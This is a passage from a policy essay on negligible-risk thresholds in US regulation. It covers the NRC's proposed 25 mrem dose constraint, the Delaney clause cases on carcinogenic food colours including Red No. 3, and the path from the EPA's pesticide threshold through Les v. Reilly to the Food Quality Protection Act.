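The statement about public doses in general comes closest to a negligible-risk threshold. A licensee that expected to give people less than 25 mrem a year would not have to consider whether it could cheaply reduce the dose further. But the 25 mrem figure is not binding. The rule itself requires only a graded approach that keeps doses within the limits. The NRC mentions the figure in the preamble as part of one acceptable method, which it plans to set out in later guidance. Licensees could propose other methods, and the NRC could revise the guidance without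 amending the rule.

For air emissions and reactor releases, 25 mrem is mainly a trigger for reports and corrective action. The present constraint on air emissions is 10 mrem. According to the NRC's preamble, a licensee that exceeded 25 mrem would have to consider corrective actions that were worth their cost. The text on air emissions is stricter and requires the licensee to take "appropriate corrective action" promptly and to prevent a recurrence. The optional standard for reactors also requires an investigation and a programme of correction if releases in a single quarter would cause more than 12.5 mrem.

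Material that met the 10 mrem criterion of 1990 could have left the NRC's control altogether and gone to an ordinary landfill or scrapyard. By contrast, the NRC proposed in 2026 to keep licensees under inspection, with records of their releases and a legal limit of 100 mrem. The agency could still intervene if a plant's doses turned out higher than expected, which would have been hard under the 1990 policy once exempt material had been released.

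The two figures have one effect in common, which is to end the duty to look for further reductions. In that respect the new figure is two and a half times looser. The difference in real doses would be smaller because, for a reactor's releases, licensees calculate the dose to an imaginary neighbour whose diet and habits give the highest exposure, whereas the 1990 criterion applied to the average person in the most exposed group.

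The new proposal also has no limit on collective dose. Suppose a licensee expected to give 10,000 people 24 mrem a year each. Their collective dose would be 240 person-rem, and by the NRC's benchmark it would be worth spending up to

240 × $5,200 = about $1.25 million a year

to avoid it. Under the planned guidance, the licensee would not have to check whether a cheaper remedy existed. A cost-benefit test that began at a certain collective dose, rather than a certain individual dose, would catch such cases.

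Exposure on that scale is unlikely from current facilities. The EPA reviewed air emissions from 412 sites licensed by the NRC or Agreement States and found that most exposed nobody to more than 1 mrem a year, and none exposed anyone to more than 10 mrem. It is therefore unclear which existing sites need a higher constraint. New facilities might benefit more, since they could be designed for larger releases.

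To show that 25 mrem is a modest dose, the NRC compares its risk with that of natural radiation, using a figure of 1 in 100 from a rule the EPA proposed in March 1989. The EPA's final rule rejected that benchmark. The EPA's opinion matters because the Clean Air Act allows it to leave these emissions to the NRC only if the NRC's rules provide an "ample margin of safety". The 10 mrem constraint helped meet that test in 1996. The NRC believes that 25 mrem could also meet it, but if the EPA disagreed, licensees might again be regulated by both agencies.

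The NRC must also reconcile its proposal with the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that includes the ALARA principle. It argues that a graded approach satisfies the treaty even if it is not called ALARA, because international standards now treat ALARA as part of "optimisation", the process of choosing the best level of protection. This argument is persuasive where licensees weigh costs against benefits, but less so below 25 mrem, where they would not have to.

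### Larger quantities without a licence

The rule of 5 October 2026 resembles the 1990 policy more closely, because it would remove some material from licensing. NRC regulations already allow anyone to possess small quantities of byproduct material, a category that includes radioactive substances made in reactors, up to a listed maximum for each substance. As the National Law Review (2026) explains, the NRC would replace this list with the one it uses to decide when licensees must label a container.

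The NRC considers the labelling list a better guide to risk because it takes account of dose limits and likely exposure. But labelling rules apply to licensees, who have radiation protection programmes, while a person who needs no licence may have no training or instruments. A quantity that is safe unlabelled in a laboratory may not be safe in a garage, so the safety of the change depends on whether the exposure assumptions behind the list hold outside licensed premises.

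The rule would also exempt Energy Department contractors who use radioactive material for certain training away from federal sites, including exercises for police and emergency crews. They would no longer have to apply for each exemption. The National Law Review points out that it is unclear how anyone would check whether the contractors met the conditions.

The NRC issued these changes as a direct final rule, a shortened procedure for changes an agency expects to be uncontroversial. The rule takes effect unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments. A companion proposal, open for comment until 4 November, allows the NRC to continue through ordinary rulemaking if it has to withdraw the direct final rule. Licensees in Agreement States cannot rely on the larger quantities until their states adopt them or formally decide not to enforce the old ones.

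### Objections and replies

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical or practical basis for changing how the NRC uses LNT or ALARA. In a statement quoted by Zhang, Chanese Forté, a scientist at the group, said that regulation should follow evidence, not "the suggestive whims of the executive branch" or the wishes of companies that would profit. The NRC met part of this objection by keeping LNT. The agency argues against ALARA mainly on grounds of cost and clarity, which are legitimate reasons for changing a rule. But it had heard similar complaints about cost before it defended ALARA in 2021, and the main change since then was the president's order.

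The expected savings are also modest. The NRC estimated them at $9.53 million a year for industry, $704,000 for itself and $244,000 for Agreement States. The industry figure is less than a third of what supporters had expected from the 1990 policy, even before adjusting for inflation. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that the savings were "quite small" compared with operating costs, and that they could disappear if workers demanded more pay for higher doses.

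The proposal would again restrict the states. Agreement States would have to delete ALARA from their own regulations and adopt the graded approach in nearly identical words. They would also have to adopt the 25 mrem constraint on air emissions. They may currently set a stricter one, and the NRC acknowledges that the Clean Air Act does not stop them from doing so. The 1992 law would not help them, because it covers only exempted waste. States could still be stricter than the NRC for most closed sites.

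The NRC's history of its radiation standards does not mention the 1990 policy, and neither does its list of related documents, which goes back to 1957. Nuclear News also leaves the policy out of its short history of ALARA. But the agency has avoided one of its 1990 mistakes, because this time it published a proposed rule and invited comments before deciding. The public could comment on the proposed 25 mrem constraint on emissions and on the plan to excuse smaller doses from analysis, but the guidance for carrying out that plan was not ready.

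Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, supports the graded approach but suspects some of the changes would replace one kind of subjectivity with another. She also worries about a provision that would let a worker receive up to 10 rem in one year if the total over five years did not exceed 25 rem. She doubts this is consistent with the evidence on cancer unless employers also consider a worker's lifetime dose.

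Bahadori favours a threshold below which licensees need not try to reduce doses to the public, but thinks the NRC should set it only after extensive consultation. He also sees a practical advantage in the present strict emissions standards, which make it easy to rebut claims that nuclear plants measurably harm the public. He thinks even a small increase in doses would make such claims harder to rebut.

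## The Delaney clause and food colours: courts refuse an exception for trivial risk

The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC decide which radiation risks are unreasonable, so the agency could choose 10 mrem in 1990 and 25 mrem in 2026. Congress gave the FDA far less freedom over chemicals that cause cancer. The Delaney clause forbids the FDA from approving an additive that causes cancer in people or animals. In 1986 the FDA approved two such dyes anyway, because it estimated their risks at well below one in a million. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial but ruled the approvals illegal.

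### What Congress enacted in 1958 and 1960

The clause exists in three versions, for food additives (1958), colours (1960) and drugs for farm animals. The 1958 version provides that no additive "shall be deemed to be safe" if it induces cancer in people or animals that eat it, or in other tests appropriate for judging food additives. Under the 1960 version, a colour that induces cancer "shall be deemed unsafe, and shall not be listed". Companies may use only colours that the FDA has listed.

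Merrill (1988) explains in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* that the government's 1958 bill only required companies to show that an additive was safe, and did not include the clause. The FDA's parent department opposed a separate ban on carcinogens until Delaney's amendment left the agency free to interpret animal tests. Officials then said that the clause did not change the law's meaning, since no company could show that a carcinogen was safe.

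Two years later the department wanted the ban. Its secretary, Arthur Flemming, told a House committee that nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. He said that because people already took in some carcinogens they could not avoid, it was more important to keep out the unnecessary ones. The NRC later argued nearly the opposite about radiation, reasoning that people who lived with so much natural radiation would accept a little more.

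Some scientists asked the committee to let the FDA permit a minute amount of a carcinogen if experts judged it probably harmless. The committee refused because such an exception would weaken the clause. Flemming promised that if scientists ever found a sound way to set safe doses, the department would ask Congress for the power to use it.

### How better chemistry made the rule stricter

The ban on carcinogens stayed the same, but it came to cover more substances as chemists learned to detect smaller traces. Until 1955 they usually reported any pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. When FDA researchers analysed 120 foods between 1980 and 1982, they found 60 chemicals, 39 of them below that limit. Merrill calculates that the methods of 1955 would probably have missed those 39.

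Toxicologists were also testing more chemicals. According to figures that the cosmetics industry gave the D.C. Circuit, scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 in 1978, when they also knew of more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. Some of these were already popular. Diabetics valued saccharin, which people had used since the early 1900s, but experiments in the early 1970s linked it to cancer in animals.

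A product could therefore become illegal even though nothing in it had changed. This weakness is peculiar to a zero-risk rule, under which every improvement in measuring instruments extends the ban. When the law permits a stated level of risk, better instruments only help officials check whether companies comply.

Even so, the FDA rarely used the clause. Merrill counted only four times that the agency had relied on it to keep a substance out of food. Companies seldom applied to use known carcinogens, and the legal definition of a food additive left out several large groups, including pesticides on raw crops and substances that the government had approved before 1958. Congress had stopped the FDA from deciding how much risk to allow, but the agency could still decide whether a substance was an additive and whether the evidence showed that it caused cancer. It chose which animal studies were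 reliable and whether tumours in one sex of one species were enough. Merrill suspected that it had been more willing to find that a new additive caused cancer than a familiar one.

### The de minimis doctrine

The *de minimis* doctrine gave the FDA another way to avoid the clause's harshest results. In *Alabama Power v. Costle*, a 1979 case about air pollution, Judge Harold Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit wrote that agencies can usually exempt trivial matters from a statute unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid". He limited this power to cases where regulation would achieve little or nothing. An agency could not use it just because the costs of a useful regulation exceeded its benefits.

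The same judge applied the doctrine to food packaging in the D.C. Circuit's *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979). The FDA had banned a plastic soft-drink bottle because small amounts of acrylonitrile, a chemical left over from manufacturing, could pass into the drink. Using a test sensitive to 10 parts per billion, the agency had detected none from the newest bottle, but it inferred that some must be there from older bottles that released more of it. Before the court ruled, chemists developed a test a hundred times as sensitive.

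Leventhal noted that, in theory, a little of any material will pass into any food it touches, so on a literal reading a single molecule could make a bottle a food additive. He held that the FDA could disregard amounts "so negligible as to present no public health or safety concerns", and sent the case back for the agency to reconsider.

In *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985), Richard Cooper, who had defended the ban as the FDA's chief counsel, describes how the agency built on this ruling. The next important step, he writes, was a hair dye containing lead acetate, which had caused cancer in animals that ate it. A study found that each application put about half a microgram of lead into the body, compared with 35 micrograms or more already in a normal person's blood. The 1960 clause has a separate part for colours that people do not swallow, under which a test counts only if it is appropriate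 for that use. In 1980 the FDA decided that feeding studies were not appropriate for a hair dye and approved the product.

In 1982 the agency announced that it could also approve an additive containing a carcinogenic impurity if the additive as a whole did not cause cancer in tests. Under this reading, the clause barred only additives that were themselves carcinogenic.

### Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19

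Cosmetics companies had used the dyes Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19 for years. In August 1986 the FDA listed both for external use, in products such as face powder and nail polish, while acknowledging that they caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk, at worst, as one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and claimed an inherent power to exempt any additive with a lifetime risk below one in a million.

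If all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time had faced the worst-case risk from Red No. 19, about 27 would have developed cancer from it over 70 years. For Orange No. 17, the chance of even a single case would have been about 1 in 80. In *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* (1988), a brief to the Supreme Court, the Justice Department claimed that in all likelihood neither dye would ever give anyone cancer. That was a safe claim about the orange dye, but for the red one it depended on how far the panel had overstated the risk, though the panel had chosen cautious assumptions at every stage.

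The estimates were also less reliable than they looked. In 1985 FDA scientists had argued that nobody could soundly estimate the risk from five cancer-causing colours then under review, because the colours were complex mixtures and nobody knew which components caused the cancer or how fast they passed through skin. The scientists and the FDA's commissioner recommended a ban. Cooper considered the evidence overwhelming that the health secretary, Margaret Heckler, or someone on her immediate staff overruled them after the industry appealed to her and to the White House budget office.

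Public Citizen, the consumer group that later sued over the NRC's policy, challenged the approval of the two dyes. It did not dispute the risk estimates, and the court assumed they were right. The court therefore had to decide whether the FDA could legally approve a carcinogenic dye when the risk was tiny.

### Why the court refused

Judge Stephen Williams, who later wrote the 1991 opinion on the NRC's policy, had considerable sympathy for the FDA. He noted that eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural mould poison, every 250 days carries a lifetime risk of one in a million. Spending 17 hours a year in Denver instead of Washington, DC, supposedly carries the same risk, though on the NRC's 1990 figures it would be nearer five in a million. Red No. 19 posed one-ninth of the risk from the peanuts.

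Williams also saw that the ban could make people less safe. The clause applied only to cancer, and the law was more flexible about other hazards. A company barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of one in 20 million might switch to a dye that was toxic in some other way, with a lifetime risk of one in 10 million.

He nevertheless concluded, "with some reluctance", that the clause had no exception for trivial risks. His main reason was the wording, which barred the FDA from listing a colour once it found that the colour induced cancer in animals. The neighbouring provision on other hazards required the agency to weigh exposure, cumulative effects and other factors, which suggested that Congress had deliberately withheld such discretion for carcinogens.

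The history of the 1960 law supported this reading, since the House committee had considered and rejected a proposal very like the FDA's exemption. The government replied that the committee had been debating whether some doses carry no risk at all, whereas the FDA claimed only that the risk was very small. Williams accepted the distinction but thought it hurt the government's case, because if Congress would not allow a dose that experts believed harmless, it could hardly have meant to allow one with a real risk, however small.

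The usual practical argument for a negligible-risk threshold, that it saves officials' time, did not support an exemption either. The FDA had already reviewed the animal tests and found that the dyes caused cancer, which was enough to ban them. It then had to do a further risk assessment to justify keeping them, so exempting the dyes took more work than banning them would have.

Williams thought Congress could have had sensible reasons for an absolute ban. Its members were alarmed about cancer and thought little would be lost by banning a few colours. Delaney had said colours had no value apart from "eye appeal". Congress could also correct any mistake later. Williams suggested the time to do so "may well have arrived", but said the court could not make the correction itself.

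Merrill also argued that the exemption made the clause redundant. An additive with a significant cancer risk would fail the general safety test anyway, so if additives with insignificant risks were exempt, the clause would never change the outcome. According to Cooper, the government had considered exempting only additives below a lower cut-off, such as a risk of one in 100 million. On the panel's figures, that would have exempted Orange No. 17 but not Red No. 19. The government rejected the idea, although it would have been easier to reconcile with what Congress had written.

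### The argument about "induce"

While the case was in progress, the FDA published a second justification, arguing that "induce cancer" was a technical legal term that meant more than causing tumours in laboratory animals. Under this reading, a dye that produced cancer only at very high doses and posed a trivial risk in normal use did not "induce cancer". Merrill reports that the Justice Department had insisted on the change.

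The argument had the advantage of relying on the words of the statute, whereas the claim to an inherent exemption would have overridden them. But the FDA had stated plainly in 1986 that the two dyes induced cancer in animals, and it had rejected industry objections to the tests. Williams noted that toxicologists routinely gave animals high doses, in both 1960 and 1987, because they could study only a few animals for a short time. Congress knew the FDA would rely on such tests. He concluded that the agency was asking the same question in different words.

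The cosmetics industry feared the ruling would spread to food. Its trade association warned that vitamins C and D, calcium and protein had all caused cancer in some animal tests, so a strict reading could leave Americans without a healthy food supply. One of the association's lawyers, Peter Barton Hutt, had helped establish the one-in-a-million level when he was the FDA's chief counsel. Williams answered that the law on food additives excluded substances that experts generally recognised as safe, and that Congress would surely step in if the FDA had to ban essential foods.

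The association asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Justice Department advised against it. Government lawyers were "troubled by some of its implications", but they pointed out that no other appeals court had ruled differently and that the government was still working out its own position. The EPA was then considering a similar exemption for pesticides in processed food. The 1987 ruling stood, and the FDA still treats it as binding.

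### The exceptions that survived

A court had already upheld the FDA's policy on impurities. The case concerned Green No. 5, a colour for drugs and cosmetics that contained traces of p-toluidine, which causes cancer in animals. Chemists had found the contamination only after they began using a more sensitive technique. The dye as a whole did not cause cancer when the FDA tested it, so the agency judged the impurity under the general safety standard, which requires a reasonable certainty of no harm. Users would take in at most 50 billionths of a gram a day. Their estimated lifetime cancer risk was at most 1 in 30 million by one method and 1 in 300 million by another.

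In *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984), Glenn Scott argued that the Delaney clause barred any colour containing any amount of a carcinogen. The Sixth Circuit disagreed. Congress had listed impurities among the things to consider under the general safety standard but had not mentioned them in the Delaney clause, so the court found it reasonable for the FDA to apply the clause only to the colour as a whole.

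This makes sense as a reading of the statute but not as a way of sorting risks. A study of a few hundred animals cannot detect a risk of 1 in 30 million, so a negative result for Green No. 5 did not show that its impurity was harmless. The table compares the colours that the FDA tried to approve. The estimates come from different assessments, so small differences between them mean little.

| Substance | Highest estimated lifetime cancer risk | Result | Legal reason |
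|---|---|---|---|
| Lead acetate in hair dye | Well below 1 in a million | FDA approved it in 1980 | Feeding tests not appropriate for a hair dye |
| Impurity in Green No. 5 | 1 in 30 million | Court upheld approval in 1984 | Dye as a whole did not cause cancer in tests |
| Red No. 19 | 1 in 9 million | Court rejected approval in 1987 | Dye itself caused cancer in animals |
| Orange No. 17 | 1 in 19 billion | Court rejected approval in 1987 | Dye itself caused cancer in animals |

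The risk from Orange No. 17 was more than 600 times smaller than the risk the FDA could lawfully allow from Green No. 5. The legal difference depended on when the FDA called a risk trivial. The agency could do so while deciding whether a substance was an additive at all, whether a test was appropriate, or whether an impurity made the whole product unsafe, but not after finding that the additive itself caused cancer.

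The exception for packaging survived for the same reason. Williams wrote, correctly, that the *Monsanto* ruling concerned only the definition of a food additive and that nobody in that opinion had suggested acrylonitrile was a carcinogen. But Cooper recalled that the FDA had by then concluded that acrylonitrile probably caused cancer in rats, so the precedent was closer to a Delaney clause case than the text of the ruling suggests. The agency later approved some packaging containing traces of the chemical.

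The 1987 ruling on the dyes left open whether the FDA could make an exception for a carcinogenic food additive, as opposed to a colour, if the risk was trivial. The agency had already relied on such an exception in 1985 to let coffee companies keep removing caffeine with methylene chloride, a solvent that causes cancer in animals. An appeals court dismissed Public Citizen's challenge to that decision as premature in 1987, and later dismissed the challenge to the NRC's policy on similar grounds. The FDA noted in the Federal Register (2025) that another appeals court rejected an exception for food additives in 1992, in a case about pesticides that the law then treated as food additives. In 2018 the FDA itself said that the clause barred a carcinogenic food additive however low the probability of cancer.

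Cooper had warned in 1985 that the FDA was moving too fast. He thought an exception for trivial risks was good policy, and noted that most Republicans on the House committee overseeing the agency wanted Congress to enact one. But for 25 years both supporters and critics had understood the Delaney clause to allow no risk at all. He argued that such a large change would last only if Congress accepted it, and that an agency acting alone risked losing in court or provoking a backlash. The FDA lost in court in 1987, and the NRC's policy provoked a backlash in 1990.

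### Red No. 3

The FDA still uses the clause to take products off the market. In 2018 it cited the clause to withdraw approval from several synthetic flavours. In November 2026 it did so again to revoke approval for certain uses of methylene chloride and two other solvents in making food colours (*FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives*, Food Safety Magazine, 2026). It also noted that the industry had abandoned some of these uses. Consumer groups complained that technicalities could still let carcinogens into food (Zimmerman, *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production*, 2026).

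The best-known recent case is Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets, cakes, frozen desserts and some medicines. The FDA permanently approved it for food in 1969 but gave it only provisional approval for cosmetics. In the 1987 case, Public Citizen asked the court to cancel the provisional approval, but the court declined to rule because the FDA was still studying how the dye caused tumours in rats. In 1990 the agency let the cosmetics approval lapse because of those tumours but left the food approval in place, so companies could keep using the dye in food for the next 35 years.

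The Center for Science in the Public Interest and other groups petitioned the FDA in 2022 to apply the clause to food and swallowed drugs as well. They relied mainly on two long feeding studies, published together in 1987, in which male rats developed thyroid tumours on a diet containing up to 4% dye. The dye appears to raise the level of a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, which then grows too much and can develop tumours. Female rats in the studies did not develop these tumours, nor did mice, gerbils or dogs in other tests.

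The FDA granted the petition in January 2025, but it used most of its order in the Federal Register to defend the dye. Rodents are much more sensitive than people to this kind of hormonal change, and studies in people had not shown that the dye consistently affects thyroid hormones. The agency estimated that the heaviest consumers take in 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while the highest dose with no thyroid effect in male rats was 35.8 milligrams. It called this a 210-fold margin, although the two figures differ by a factor of about 143. Both exceed the factor of 100 that regulators typically use to set a safe dose from animal tests.

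The FDA concluded that the dye met the general standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm. The FDA (2025) said that claims of a risk to people "are not supported by the available scientific information". It revoked the approval anyway, as a matter of law, because the dye had caused cancer in male rats. The agency refused a request for an advisory committee because nobody seriously disputed that the rats had developed cancer, though several companies and scientists might have welcomed a debate about how the tumours arose.

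Red No. 3 had a stronger case for an exception than the dyes of 1986. The FDA had argued that those dyes posed a very small risk to people. In 2025 it said that the mechanism behind the rat tumours does not occur in people. The clause allows no exception on either ground. It also doesn't ensure that a replacement will be safer, because another dye only has to meet the general standard, which Red No. 3 already met, and not cause cancer in tests.

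Consumer Reports' *One Year After RFK Called For Phase Out of Harmful Dyes* (2026) calls the dye "a known carcinogen", which is true of male rats but misleading about people. The group also links synthetic dyes to hyperactivity in some children, which may be more relevant to human health but played no part in the legal basis for the ban, because the Delaney clause covers only cancer. In the group's March 2026 survey of 2,212 American adults, 66% said companies should have to stop using synthetic dyes in food altogether.

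Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using Red No. 3, and makers of ingested drugs have until 18 January 2028. Products made with certified dye before those dates will remain legal.

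## The Delaney clause and pesticides: a threshold struck down and then enacted

Congress has never allowed the FDA to approve a carcinogenic food colour on the grounds that its risk is trivial, but it did change the law for pesticides. In 1988 the EPA, which limits pesticide residues in food, decided to permit carcinogenic residues with a lifetime risk below one in a million. A federal court ruled this illegal in 1992. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney clause, with no recorded votes against. The House committee that wrote the new standard said it expected the EPA to keep treating a one-in-a-million risk as negligible.

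### Raw crops and processed food

Regulators call the legal limit for a pesticide residue a tolerance. A 1954 law required tolerances for raw crops to protect public health but also to take account of the need for "an adequate, wholesome, and economical food supply". The EPA could therefore accept some cancer risk in return for better harvests.

Pesticide residues in processed food were legal if they did not exceed the tolerance for the raw crop. If processing concentrated a residue above that level, or if someone applied the pesticide during or after processing, the law treated the residue as a food additive. The Delaney clause then barred the residue if the pesticide caused cancer in animals.

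GAO's *Options to Achieve a Single Regulatory Standard* (1994) illustrates the result with tomatoes. If the EPA allowed 5 parts per million of a carcinogenic pesticide on raw tomatoes, canned tomatoes containing 4 parts per million would be legal, but tomato paste containing 6 would be illegal. This would be so however small the risk, and even though cooks normally dilute the paste.

The clause also affected fresh food. Farmers often can't predict whether a factory will process their crop, so the EPA generally refused a tolerance for the raw crop if it could not approve the processed form. A pesticide that became concentrated in apple pomace, the pulp left after pressing, could lose its approval for all apples.

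The clause restricted new pesticides more than old ones. By 1987 the EPA had used it to refuse tolerances for weakly carcinogenic new products, but had never used it to revoke an old tolerance, usually because the agency lacked good data. Farmers therefore kept using some older pesticides that were more dangerous than the new ones the EPA had refused.

### What a uniform threshold would change

The EPA asked for outside advice in 1985. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) estimated the cancer risk from 28 pesticides and compared four possible rules. Under each rule, a pesticide that failed the test on a crop would lose its tolerances for both the raw and processed crop.

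| Test | Residues that count | Reduction in estimated cancer risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | Raw and processed food | 100% |
| Zero risk | Processed food only | 55% |
| One in a million | Raw and processed food | 98% |
| One in a million | Processed food only | 35% |

The 98% and 55% figures, which supporters of a threshold often quoted, seem to show that allowing a small risk protects people better than allowing none, but only because the two rules covered different foods. About 45% of the estimated risk came from foods the clause did not cover, namely meat, milk and the many fruits and vegetables that the EPA considered to have no processed form. When applied to the same residues, the zero-risk rule always removed more risk than the threshold did.

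The committee understood this and said it would not endorse a threshold unless the EPA applied it to all pesticides and all food. It rejected a zero-risk rule for all food because some farmers would have had no good way to control plant diseases. Under the wider threshold, the EPA would have revoked only 32% of the tolerances for the 28 pesticides. The other 68% accounted for just 2% of the estimated risk, so banning those uses would have reduced the risk very little.

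The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. The committee assumed that every residue was at the legal maximum, and it used estimates of each pesticide's potency that had not been formally peer reviewed. It also ignored benefits, which the EPA could still use to justify larger risks on raw crops. But ten pesticides on 15 foods accounted for nearly 80% of the risk, so a threshold could plausibly remove most of it.

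The study also found that banning pesticides one at a time could backfire. Fungicides accounted for about 60% of the estimated risk, and many were substitutes for one another. If the EPA banned one, farmers might switch to another that was equally or more carcinogenic.

### The 1988 policy and *Les v. Reilly*

In October 1988 the EPA announced that it would read the Delaney clause as making an exception for negligible risks, generally defined as an added cancer risk of no more than one in a million over a 70-year lifetime. In *The Delaney Clause*, Szmedra and Ferguson (1991) expected the policy to let safer new pesticides onto the market and linked it to the 98% reduction. That was too optimistic, because the EPA would still allow larger risks on raw crops if the benefits were great enough and no processed food needed its own tolerance.

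The agency used the exception to keep tolerances for four pesticides that it had approved before it found them to be carcinogenic:

- benomyl on raisins and in tomato products;
- mancozeb on raisins and in the bran and flour of several grains;
- phosmet in cottonseed oil;
- trifluralin in peppermint and spearmint oils.

In May 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, petitioned the EPA to revoke these and other tolerances. California, Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, joined the petition. The EPA refused to revoke the tolerances for the four pesticides, and the petitioners went to court.

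They won in the Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992). Judge Mary Schroeder followed the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about food colours because the two clauses had almost identical wording. She held that the EPA had no discretion to approve an additive once it found that the additive caused cancer. In support, she cited a 1980 textbook by Richard Merrill and Peter Barton Hutt. Hutt, who had helped to establish the one-in-a-million level at the FDA, now represented a party that had intervened on the EPA's side.

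The EPA argued that Congress had never meant to regulate pesticides so rigidly under the law on food additives. But Delaney had proposed the clause largely because the FDA had decided to allow small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food. He had told Congress that the door this decision opened "should be slammed shut and locked".

The agency also cited the 1987 study to argue that an exception would make the law more sensible. Schroeder did not dispute the study's criticism of the clause, but noted that bills to allow negligible risks were already before Congress. "If there is to be a change," she wrote, "it is for Congress to direct." In February 1993, the Supreme Court declined to review the case.

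### The pressure after the ruling

The EPA soon listed 32 pesticides that the ruling might affect. Carol Browner, its new head, said the agency did not think any of them posed an unreasonable risk. GAO reported in 1994 that the EPA expected the ruling to end about 100 uses of some 30 pesticides unless the agency changed its other policies. Industry groups predicted smaller harvests and higher food prices, while some environmental and public health groups thought the bans would speed up the development of safer products.

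A second lawsuit, *California v. Browner*, added deadlines. *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Turner, 1998) describes the settlement, which the parties proposed in October 1994 and the court approved the following February. The EPA had six months to decide whether 35 pesticides with 53 processed-food tolerances violated the clause, and 18 months to make final decisions on those that did. It had longer to review 83 raw-food tolerances and studies of about 90 pesticides.

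The clause removed few pesticides from food. By August 1996 the EPA had completed revocations for only three, partly because manufacturers obtained delays. The EPA also found that mancozeb on raisins did not need a processed-food tolerance, because processors washed the fruit, leaving less residue than the law allowed on grapes.

Turner, a lawyer who had long campaigned on food safety, concludes from such cases that both sides exaggerated the inconsistency in the law. The clause had never banned all carcinogenic residues in processed food. The EPA could have kept more pesticides legal by raising the tolerances for raw crops, so that residues in the processed food no longer exceeded them.

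Turner is right about what the clause covered, and the House committee's summary of the law was misleading on this point. But under the proposed solution, the EPA would have raised the limit on fresh grapes to make raisins legal. That would have been a strange way to comply with a law against carcinogens, because it would have made neither food safer. The legality of a residue would still have depended on whether processing concentrated it, which is a poor measure of the risk.

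### The 1996 bargain

By early 1993 people on both sides of the debate were willing to accept a threshold. Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Henry Waxman, Democrats who wanted stricter regulation of pesticides, had sponsored a bill with a risk limit of one in a million. The industry wanted Congress to adopt the negligible-risk standard that the EPA had used. Waxman complained in the Los Angeles Times article *High Court Review May Reignite Pesticide Debate* that the clause imposed "very strict standards on a really small slice" of the food supply and loose ones on everything else.

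They still disagreed about benefits and about how far to tighten the rules for fresh food. An industry-backed bill, H.R. 1627, had more than 240 House sponsors. The Environmental Working Group (EWG) called it the "Pesticide Deregulation Act". In July 1996 the House Commerce Committee replaced the part of the bill on food residues. The EWG then supported the revised bill, which became the Food Quality Protection Act.

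The act changed the definition of a food additive to exclude all pesticide residues, so the Delaney clause no longer applied to them. It left the clause unchanged, so the FDA could still apply it to Red No. 3 in 2025. A single standard now covered residues in raw and processed food. The EPA could approve a tolerance only if there was "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure". Aggregate exposure meant total exposure from all foods and other sources, such as drinking water, but excluded exposure at work.

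For cancer, the threshold appears only in the legislative history. The House Committee on Commerce's *Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* (1996), the report that accompanied the bill, says a residue meets the standard if any increase in lifetime risk is no greater than "negligible". The committee understood that the EPA interpreted this as one in a million and expected the agency to keep doing so. If the EPA changed its interpretation, the committee wanted it to issue a regulation and show that the new interpretation protected the public equally well.

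A risk limit of one in a million for each pesticide was stricter than the same limit for each crop, which the 1987 study had considered. A pesticide used on 20 crops could pass a crop-by-crop test with a total risk of 20 in a million, but it would fail the new test. The act required the EPA to consider the cumulative effects of pesticides that harmed the body in the same way, but it did not limit the combined risk from all pesticides.

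To protect infants and children from harms other than cancer, the act multiplied the usual safety factor of 100 by ten, unless reliable data showed that a different margin was safe. If a pesticide had no effect on animals at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the safe daily dose for people would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. The extra factor did not apply to the one-in-a-million cancer threshold, but the EPA had to consider how much of each food children ate and whether they were especially sensitive to the pesticide.

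Farmers kept a limited exception for benefits. The EPA could retain an existing tolerance that exceeded the cancer threshold if the pesticide protected consumers from a greater health risk, or if losing it would significantly disrupt the food supply. The risk in any year could be up to ten times the normal annual level, but the lifetime risk could be no more than double the normal limit. With a normal limit of one in a million over 70 years, someone exposed at the highest annual rate would reach the lifetime maximum in

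2 in a million ÷ 1 in 7 million a year = 14 years.

The act also gave the EPA ten years to review all existing tolerances and exemptions, of which the agency counted 9,728. The 1987 study had found that about 90% of the estimated cancer risk came from uses approved before 1978, and the review dealt with this problem by covering those older uses.

### The votes and the supporters

The Commerce Committee approved the bill 45 to 0 on 17 July 1996. The House passed it 417 to 0 on 23 July, and the Senate did so by unanimous consent the next day. President Bill Clinton signed it on 3 August, according to the U.S. Congress's legislative history (1996).

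In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record (1996), Waxman called the legislation "a bill of winners" and listed 15 environmental, health and consumer groups that supported it, including the NRDC, Consumers Union and the National PTA. A coalition of farmers and food companies also supported it.

That was easier to say in July 1996, before the EPA began its reviews. Farmers would lose pesticides they had expected to keep if the new standard proved much stricter, and consumers would eat residues that the clause would have banned if the standard proved looser. Turner noted that environmental groups and industry both supported the act but expected different outcomes.

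### Critics on both sides

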